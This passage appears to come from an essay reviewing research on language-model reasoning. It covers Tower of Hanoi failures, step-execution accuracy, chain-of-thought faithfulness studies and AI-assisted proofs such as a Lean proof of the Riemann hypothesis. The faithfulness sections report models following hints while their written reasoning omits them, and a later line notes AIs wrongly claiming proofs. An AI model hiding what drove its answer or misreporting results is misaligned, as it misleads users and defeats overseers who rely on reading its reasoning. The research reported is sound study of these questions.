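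Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether output limits explained the failures by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. They often made long series of legal moves that went back and forth without progress. Limited output space can't explain this, and neither can careless slips, since the moves were legal; the models were no longer tracking their place in the solution.

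Another objection is that the models should not have been asked for a list of moves. Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, though from only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so producing one reveals little about reasoning. This is fair, because programming courses have used the puzzle as an exercise for decades. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought it artificial to test models without a code interpreter. According to The Decoder, he asked why people should judge a language model without a tool that ordinary chatbots already have. Testing a model with an interpreter is a better guide to what AI can do, but it shows less about how far the written steps can go on their own.

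Shojaee and colleagues found that putting the algorithm in the prompt made little difference. They took this as evidence that models can't follow logical steps, but it is also what we should expect if the models already knew the method. The researchers got the same result with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, but the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle only involves trying every legal move and going back after a dead end. Anyone who followed it by hand would still have to search for the solution, so this second test shows little about following instructions.

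Chan also defended the shorter chains of thought, saying it is good judgement to look for an alternative to writing out thousands of error-prone moves. This is plausible for the Tower of Hanoi, where some models commented on the length, but a River Crossing solution has only a few moves.

### How small slips add up

A model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it occasionally picks a bad one. To test whether this caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token. It still collapsed, and slightly earlier. It failed at eight disks, whereas with random choice it had solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time and failed at nine. This rules out random choice as the cause, but not occasional mistakes, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

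If each move is right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, the probability of solving the whole puzzle is:

$$P(\text{solved})=p^{\,2^n-1}$$

The table gives this probability in percent.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) | 12 disks (4,095) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73 | 8 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 97 | 77 | 36 | 2 |
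| 99.99% | 99.7 | 97 | 90 | 66 |

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves will usually fail the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, which takes at least 1,023 moves. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 80% of the time will drop to 64%, 41%, 17% and 3% as four more disks are added one at a time. On a graph this looks like a collapse, even though the model's error rate per move hasn't changed.

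DeepSeek-R1's results fit this pattern. Its success rate of 18.2% with eight disks implies an accuracy of 99.3% per move, which would give a success rate of about 3% with nine disks. At that rate, 25 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, so a score of zero is unsurprising.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on each move of the Tower of Hanoi must have fallen as the number of disks grew. With ten disks, its first mistake typically came around move 100, which suggests about 99% accuracy per move. At that rate it would have solved the five-disk puzzle only 73% of the time, but its score there was nearly perfect. With 12 disks it sometimes failed before move 50. A system that follows the same procedure at every size shouldn't become less accurate per move as the puzzle grows.

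The River Crossing results fit the simple formula even less well. The same model made its first mistake at about move 4 of an 11-move solution. If it had made mistakes at that rate in the Tower of Hanoi, it would have failed almost every five-disk puzzle, so it evidently had no working method for River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. Unfamiliarity may well have played a part, but River Crossing also requires some search, while the Tower of Hanoi requires none once you know the method. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

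### Testing execution alone

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a September 2025 paper, Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested how well models execute a method when they don't have to find it themselves. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then a series of words whose numbers the models had to look up and add to a running total. The task required no planning or prior knowledge, so any failure had to be in execution.

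Their starting point was the same arithmetic, turned round to give the number of steps that a model can complete with a 50% chance of success:

$$H=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy the number of steps rises to 693, and at 99.99% to 6,931. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the model useful for tasks ten times as long.

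The researchers found that larger models could execute many more steps, even when smaller ones were perfect on the first. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models became more likely to make a mistake when the preceding text contained their earlier mistakes. The researchers confirmed this by deliberately inserting errors into that text. Bubeck had noticed something similar in GPT-4, which made further mistakes while justifying its first one. Larger models also showed this effect, but recent reasoning models did not. GPT-5 could execute more than 1,000 steps in a single response, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

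Elliot Meyerson and colleagues went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published in November 2025. Their system completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and divided the work as follows:

1. Each call to the model asked for one move. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a simple rule for choosing the next: move the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction, then make the only legal move that leaves it where it is, and so on in alternation.
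2. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong.
3. It repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and then made that move.

Voting makes an enormous difference. If each answer is right with probability *p*, there is only one wrong alternative and mistakes are independent, the chance that the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first is:

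$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

Without voting, a model that is 99.8% accurate would make a mistake about every 500 moves and would have practically no chance of reaching a million moves without one. Requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a wrong move to about eight in a billion, and the whole run then succeeds about 99% of the time.

This shows that a language model can complete a long task, but people supplied the method, and ordinary software kept track of the disks and counted the votes. It also helps explain why Gemini failed with eight disks when it was given only a few moves to work out at a time. Gemini had to work out from the position alone which part of the solution it had reached, while GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, had a rule that depended only on the information in front of it. Liang and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale, where accuracy fell because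 the written steps no longer contained everything the model needed.

GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games in 2026 support the same conclusion, this time in a task where nobody supplied the method. Astra did much better when the software preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. Models of this generation can therefore work out unfamiliar rules and apply them over a long series of moves, whereas the models in the Apple study often failed to apply rules they had been told.

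## Whether the written steps are the reasoning

A chain of thought reads like a person thinking aloud, and some researchers treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought and estimated that 21.7% relied on this interpretation for their main method or for a claim about safety. The interpretation combines three separate claims: that the steps helped the model reach the answer, that the answer follows logically from them, and that they faithfully reflect what produced it.

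Barez and colleagues use the example of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. Each of the three imaginary responses in the table has only one of the three properties.

| What the model writes | What happened | Helpful? | Valid? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jumble containing "13", "=" and "hypotenuse", then 30 | The model used the 13 in the jumble and would have failed without it | Yes | No | No |
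| The full derivation, then 30 | The model remembered 30 from training and would have given it anyway | No | Yes | No |
| "A professor says 32, so I'll go with 32" | The model copied the professor's answer and would have done so without writing anything | No | No | Yes |

Models score higher when they write out steps, but this shows only that the steps help. Barez and colleagues list sound logic among the conditions for a faithful chain, though they concede that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. It is clearer to keep validity separate from faithfulness.

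Faithfulness has several parts, even leaving aside whether the reasoning is valid. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires that the chain contain the information behind the answer, that the answer depend on the chain, and that the prompt influence the answer only through the chain. A chain can meet any one of these conditions and fail another, so testing only one cannot establish that the chain is faithful.

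### Hints that models leave out

The best-known tests check whether something missing from the written steps influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for their choice that never mentioned the position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

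In 2025 Anthropic gave reasoning models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training than on size. The exact figures are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But the range is too wide for any single rate to be typical of all reasoning models.

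Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. A network does many things at once, so any short account in words must leave some out. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains did not mention the hint. When they replaced some of these chains with three dots, the answer often changed, so the chains had been contributing to it.

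They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint was close to 90% for a small Gemma model but below 50% for the other two models. When hints were hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, sampling more chains hardly raised this chance.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of a chain false. But someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer usually has only one chain to read, and that reader gains little from knowing that another chain might have mentioned the professor. Lack of space can't fully explain the omissions, since Young notes that in Anthropic's study the chains that left out the hint tended to be longer. Leaving out the hint is also more serious than leaving out a minor detail, because the hint was the reason the answer changed.

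### When the answer depends on the chain

A hint that gives the answer outright leaves the model with nothing to work out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that a model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time when it had received the suggestion, up from 37% when it had not. Most chains written without the suggestion included a step that lastingly changed the likely outcome, but most of those written with it did not. The hint tests may therefore be a poor guide to chains on problems that a model can't solve immediately.

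Anthropic had already found that how much a model's answer depends on its chain of thought varies widely between tasks. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains short and asked a 175-billion-parameter model for its answer. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Inserting a mistake into the chain gave similar results. A 13-billion-parameter model depended on its chain more than the larger model did on seven of eight tasks, and both depended on it less for easier sums.

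Lanham and colleagues describe the larger model's reasoning as less faithful, but they measured how much the answer depended on the chain of thought. A model that can answer a science question immediately doesn't need its own explanation, even if the explanation is accurate. They acknowledge that they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers.

Jia and Mu confirmed the effect of difficulty in newer models in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). They took problems that a model had solved, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma 2 9B carried the error through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on a test of general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The other tests used a different kind of alteration from GSM8K, so Jia and Mu also made the same kind of numerical change as on GSM8K to harder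 arithmetic problems, where the model carried 64.5% of the errors through.

A model that still gets the right answer may have ignored the altered step or noticed the mistake. Jia and Mu used another model to tell these cases apart, but the proportion it classified as ignoring the step ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions they gave it. The low figure for GSM8K therefore does not prove that the written steps had no effect on the answers there. The high figures do show that the written steps affected the answers to hard problems. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in two large reasoning models, which settled on an answer early in the chain when a question needed only recall.

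If a model has to write in order to work something out, its writing should show some trace of the work. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* tested this in 2025 by giving a model clues to the answers of mathematics questions it had failed ten times out of ten. Some clues stated the answer, while others needed work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. Among 21,272 chains in which the model couldn't use the clue without writing, the researchers found only three that plausibly hid both the clue and the steps for working it out.

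That result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, which a chain meets if it either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step. A model could claim to have seen the numbers in a dream and still pass if it wrote out the calculation. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, the chains were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. The prompt also pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. The chains were still informative, since a second model that read them without seeing the clues identified 99.3% of the cases where a model had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

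Dhoot and Hao's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026) found the same division in 11 newer models. When a hint stated a wrong answer outright, models followed it without acknowledging it more often than they chose that answer without the hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. When the hint was a small calculation, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that used the hint generally wrote out the calculation. They may have followed fewer of these hints because they couldn't work them out or were less willing to, so the small difference isn't by itself a sign of honesty.

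Models also differ in which problems they need to write out. Most of the models needed to write out steps to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. A chain of thought that is informative about one model can therefore be optional for a stronger one. Dhoot and Hao found that models often wrote out the calculation even when they didn't need to.

### Chains that a program can check

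Most chains of thought are in ordinary language, which makes it hard to check automatically whether they are valid. Ye, Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) by generating synthetic word problems, called iGSM, from a known network of quantities. In one such problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in a marsh. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. Numbers start again from 0 after 22, like hours on a 23-hour clock:

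```
ilea per manatee               18
manatees per marsh             3 + 18 = 21
salivary glands per manatee    21
organs per manatee             21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16
organs per marsh               21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14
```

Ye and colleagues trained a network the size of a small GPT-2 on such problems and their solutions. It solved 99% of new problems no longer than those in training, and often succeeded on longer ones. The problems had billions of possible solution templates, too many for the network to store. The network nearly always computed only the quantities the question required. Ye and colleagues concluded that it had learned to reason and plan. Tests of its internal activity suggested that it had also learned to work out relationships the training solutions never needed, which the researchers thought might hint at "where the G in AGI can come from".

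Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the training and checked the answers and the chains separately. A chain counted as valid if every quantity was defined before use, every step used the right inputs, the arithmetic was correct and the last step gave the quantity in the question. The network trained only on valid solutions to problems with up to 15 operations. The table shows its results as percentages, and the last column is a percentage of the correct answers.

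| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid chain | Share of correct answers with an invalid chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 7.5 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 39.7 | 31.6 |

On the hardest problems, nearly a third of the correct answers did not follow from the chains written for them. About half of these invalid chains would have passed a check of only the format and arithmetic, because their mistake was using the wrong quantities in a step.

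Many of the mistakes happened not to change the answer. In the manatee problem, a step that used the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands would be invalid, but the answer would still be right because both numbers are 21. Of 377 invalid chains with wrong inputs at 23 operations, 234 involved a coincidence of this kind, and in another 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the error. In such cases the network may well have followed its written steps exactly, so these chains are not evidence that the real reasoning happened elsewhere.

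### Training on nonsense

Puduppully and colleagues then trained other networks on damaged chains. Some learned from chains for unrelated problems, and others from chains in which the tokens of the first sentences were shuffled together and the rest was left intact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Chains in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
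| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From unrelated problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A network trained on chains of thought unrelated to the problems solved 82% of problems within the range of its training without ever writing a valid chain. For example, on a problem about the bones of a shark, it wrote three lines about canned peas and broth, then gave the correct answer, 11. On longer problems it did little better than always answering 0, which would be right about 15% of the time.

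The 82% is less surprising next to the last row, where a network that wrote no chain solved 87.6% of the same problems. The unrelated chains therefore gave no benefit. Most of these problems were short enough to solve in a single pass, and the network could do so despite the irrelevant text. The experiment shows that a correct answer can follow a completely irrelevant chain.

The shuffled chains are better evidence that steps can help without being valid. Shuffling 10% of the sentences, which affected 21% of the tokens, barely reduced accuracy. With 30% shuffled, the network still did much better than one that wrote no steps, although none of its chains passed the check. The shuffled text still contained the original names and numbers, so the network could perhaps use them as notes that no human reader could follow. But accuracy fell as more sentences were shuffled, so the order and meaning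 of the steps mattered for hard problems.

### What remains of the earlier reading

Ye and colleagues treated short solutions as a sign of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a network on solutions that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original network. Puduppully's network had therefore learned how much to write from its training examples.

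The original training questions also always asked about the last quantity in the network of dependencies, so a model could look selective just by working towards that quantity. To test this, the researchers kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. At 20 operations, the share of correct solutions that contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant information. The extra steps mostly led towards the quantity in the original question. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the short solutions result from how the questions are posed. This overstates the result, since more than 90% of the correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps after the question changed. The model seems to have combined a tendency to work towards the last quantity with some ability to select the steps it needed.

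Puduppully and colleagues also did not fully reproduce the earlier results. At 23 operations, Ye and colleagues reported that 76.8% of solutions had both a correct answer and a valid chain, while Puduppully and colleagues found 39.7%. If the higher figure is right, at most 23.2% of the earlier network's correct answers had invalid chains. Overall accuracy at this length also differed by ten points between two runs of the new experiment, although 68% of correct answers had valid chains in both.

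Puduppully and colleagues say that their networks are too small and artificial to support direct conclusions about leading models. They measured validity, not faithfulness, and they stress that an invalid chain doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the network. Still, their networks gave correct answers with invalid chains, even though all the training examples were valid and nothing rewarded the networks for hiding their work. This weakens the inference from a correct answer to a valid chain.

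### What a chain is evidence of

A fluent chain of thought is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, because models learn from their training text what a good explanation looks like. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the textbook method of carrying digits, although its internal activity showed a different method. A fluent chain can also lead to a wrong answer. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) tested seven models on four benchmarks and found no significant correlation between correct answers and the absence of contradictions between successive steps. With only 28 combinations of model and benchmark, the study could have missed a modest correlation.

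This weakens one argument for general intelligence in language models, that they must be reasoning because they write out sensible reasoning. Stronger evidence comes from changing the written steps and checking whether the answer changes accordingly, or from testing models on altered tasks where a memorized procedure would fail.

Unfaithful chains are equally weak evidence for the critics. A model that leaves a professor's hint out of its chain may still have combined the hint with other information about the question, and the network that wrote about canned peas must have computed its answer about the shark's bones somehow. People also give unfaithful explanations, and few would conclude from this that they cannot reason. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly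 favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

How much faithfulness matters depends on what the steps are for. It is essential if someone reads a chain of thought to find out why a model recommended a medical treatment. It matters much less for a mathematical proof, because a valid proof establishes its theorem regardless of how the model found it.

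## New mathematics as evidence

In March 2023 Bubeck told Microsoft Research that GPT-4 could not produce new knowledge, and that a model which did would give "a very clean and clear demonstration" of intelligence. He thought it plausible, though not certain, that one eventually would. His example was a future GPT-5 that proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. He then asked what it would mean if no human could understand the concepts in that proof. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that consisted entirely of Lean code.

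Unsolved problems have a major advantage over benchmarks, because a model can't recall a solution from its training data if nobody has found one. But some problems listed as open have already been solved, including Erdős problems whose solutions OpenAI's models found in existing papers. Even when a solution is new, the techniques behind it may all have been published, a person may have supplied the hardest ideas, and a company that announces one success may have had many failures. Mathematics is also only one field, so success in it doesn't by itself show general intelligence.

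### Olympiad medals and the unit distance problem

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six new problems a year, worth seven points each. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI as saying that the company's model took the 2025 papers under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs written in ordinary language. Two days later Google announced a similar result in Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Willison (2025), in a post with the same title as Google's, noted that both models scored 35 out of 42 by solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. The models could not have memorised these problems, but the organisers already had solutions to all of them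 and had chosen them for teenagers to solve in a few hours.

The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, had no known solution. It asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when there are *n* points in the plane. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by rescaling the grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point well inside a grid of whole numbers has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 gives about 8*n* pairs. Using 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 instead gives each point 32 such neighbours, or about 16*n* pairs. Each further prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number of neighbours but requires a much larger grid, so the total grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

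On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least

$$n^{1+\delta}$$

pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, checked and simplified the proof in a companion paper, Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). Erdős's grid uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. He kept this number system and used more and more primes. The model did the reverse, keeping the primes fixed and moving through a sequence of ever more complicated number systems.

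OpenAI says this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or given software for searching through proof strategies. The company ran it on a collection of Erdős problems, and it solved this one. Alon and colleagues report that it produced the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then used another OpenAI tool to improve the presentation. People chose the problem and verified the answer, but nobody gave the model a hint.

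In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. In September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, stresses how much human research came before, though. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once.

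### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to almost all complex numbers *s*. It states where the function can equal zero:

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, about 130 fewer than the standard estimate. The hypothesis implies that the estimate's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which is 1,000 for a million.

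Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his announcement, including his account of who did what. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. One of those proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, makes an expression equal zero many times over at the same point, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Alpöge was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, one of which was itself new, and he steered the work towards the corresponding setting for the real problem. The plan was to imitate the repeated zeros by chaining together many copies of a known construction, the theta lift. Claude proposed that a sum over the numbers up to *X* needed a chain of √*X* links, so a sum up to a million would need 1,000.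 Alpöge writes that this was one of tens of suggestions that astonished him, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge therefore chose the problem and supplied the analogy that set the direction, while Claude supplied much of the technical argument. They also had help from a rival company's AI, since the announcement's timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI published on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

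The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day the people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked four things:

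1. *The statement is the right one.* Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. *The code proves that statement.* Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib. This guards against code that proves something easier under the same name.
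4. *The proof is valid.* Lean's own checker and several independent ones, in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. For two of these checkers there is a formal proof, assuming standard set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. To rely on the result, a mathematician therefore has to trust one short statement and the checkers, but not Claude. Lean would have rejected the invalid reasoning chains that Puduppully and colleagues found behind some correct answers.

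Bubeck's worry about understanding has largely come true for now. As of 22 November, Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still took thirteen intermediate claims from the Lean code without proving them. This makes it hard to judge how original the proof's ideas are, though it doesn't weaken the proof as evidence of what the system can do.

### Recombining known techniques

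Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dismissed AI's mathematical results in their reply in *Nature* in early 2026, when the best examples were solutions to lesser-known Erdős problems. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they said that these results mainly showed an ability to search, recombine and iterate over existing techniques. They added that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep.

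Their point about obscurity does not apply to the later results. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem, and the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Their point about recombination fits the unit distance proof fairly well. Alon and colleagues trace its crucial ideas to earlier work in number theory, and the proof starts from Erdős's own grid. Thomas Bloom was less impressed once he learned that the proof generalised that grid. He notes that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group with the nine authors' expertise could have found the model's counterexample in about the time they spent studying it, if anyone had asked them to look for one.

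But the combination was not obvious. Sawin explains that replacing Erdős's number system with any single richer one gives no better result than his, so a mathematician who tried this would see no reason to continue. The result improves only with an infinite sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of such a sequence, but found the idea too daunting to pursue successfully. This is a poor example of pattern matching, because the approach looked unpromising to people who knew all the ideas it combined.

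Anyone who raises this objection also needs to explain what would count as more than recombination. According to Williams, Tao said in March 2026 that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new connection is also a recombination, and mathematicians would have admired a person who found it. A narrower version of the objection still holds, because the unit distance proof does not show that a model can build a new theory, and nobody yet understands the Riemann proof well enough to say whether it contains one.

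Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, suggests a way to make the disagreement quantitative. He measures a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need in order to reconstruct it, roughly as

$$2^k+t$$

where *k* is the length of the hints in bits and *t* is the time the expert then takes. The first term is there because someone without the hints could try every possible sequence of them. Ten bits allow about a thousand sequences, but 40 bits allow a trillion. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try ever more complicated number systems while keeping the primes small. Gowers suspects that the full list would be fairly short. A patient system with an encyclopaedic memory could then find the proof without especially deep insight, whereas blind search would be hopeless for a proof that needs long hints.

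Gowers called this wild speculation, but he also expected AI soon to solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had seemed. The Riemann hypothesis may be one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The number of lines is a bad guide to the argument's depth, since Rubinstein also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the first. The number of hints Claude needed would be a better measure, and Alpöge had already supplied some of the most important ones.

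### Human guidance

A few months before Alpöge's proof, an Anthropic employee had given an unreleased version of Claude much less guidance, telling it only to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the proven share of the relevant zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The later success could be due to Alpöge's guidance, a better model, OpenAI's result of 6 October or all three. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but the less spectacular unit distance result is better evidence of what a model can do alone.

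Other results also make it hard to give the credit to human experts. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, solved a 60-year-old problem by giving it to ChatGPT. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the proof used a method that no human had thought of. Williams says OpenAI's October release contained 706 significant results. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's figure of 377 and adds that most came from a single prompt. Even if the lower figure is right, expert steering can't be the main explanation for so many results.

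People still chose nearly all of these problems. Marcus and his co-authors were right that the systems depend on people to formulate tasks. Solving a famous problem doesn't show that a model could have come up with a good problem itself.

### Search and selection

A system can also make up for weaker judgement with more attempts. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its developers gave it the unit distance problem and switched off internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system used earlier partial results, objections and failed attempts to choose its next strategy. In the resulting 22-page draft, it independently reached the central structure of OpenAI's solution. However, the developers had picked the problem after OpenAI solved it, so unlike earlier readers of Erdős's problem, they knew it was within reach.

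Search does not rule out reasoning, because mathematicians try and abandon ideas too. The test is how well the system chooses what to try. Arul Shankar read the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof and found that the model ran quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, mostly in search of a counterexample. Once it reached the crucial idea, it worked out the proof methodically. This doesn't look like blind trial and error, though a chain of thought is imperfect evidence of what the network was doing.

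Selection is a more serious problem, because one success, like GPT-4's unicorn, can't show how often a model succeeds. Daniel Litt observes that the best autonomous results have come from running models through whole lists of problems and keeping the ones they solve. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of problems in its collection that the model failed to solve. Wood warns that the published success leaves out all the times an AI has wrongly claimed a proof.

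The Riemann hypothesis is much less open to this criticism, because people had named it in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that it was reasonable to suspect that AI was just solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, until it solved the one people had most often named as a warning sign. Bubeck had named it too. Shortly before the proof, a group of experienced forecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

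### Automatic checking

Mathematics suits these systems because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. A system that made one mistake per million lines would still make about 17 in a proof of 17 million lines, and any of them could invalidate the proof. With the proof checker Lean, the system can find the faulty line and try again. Small errors ruined long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, but Lean's checks stop them from accumulating in a proof.

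Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof. The theorem still holds, but Lean has not checked the written proof.

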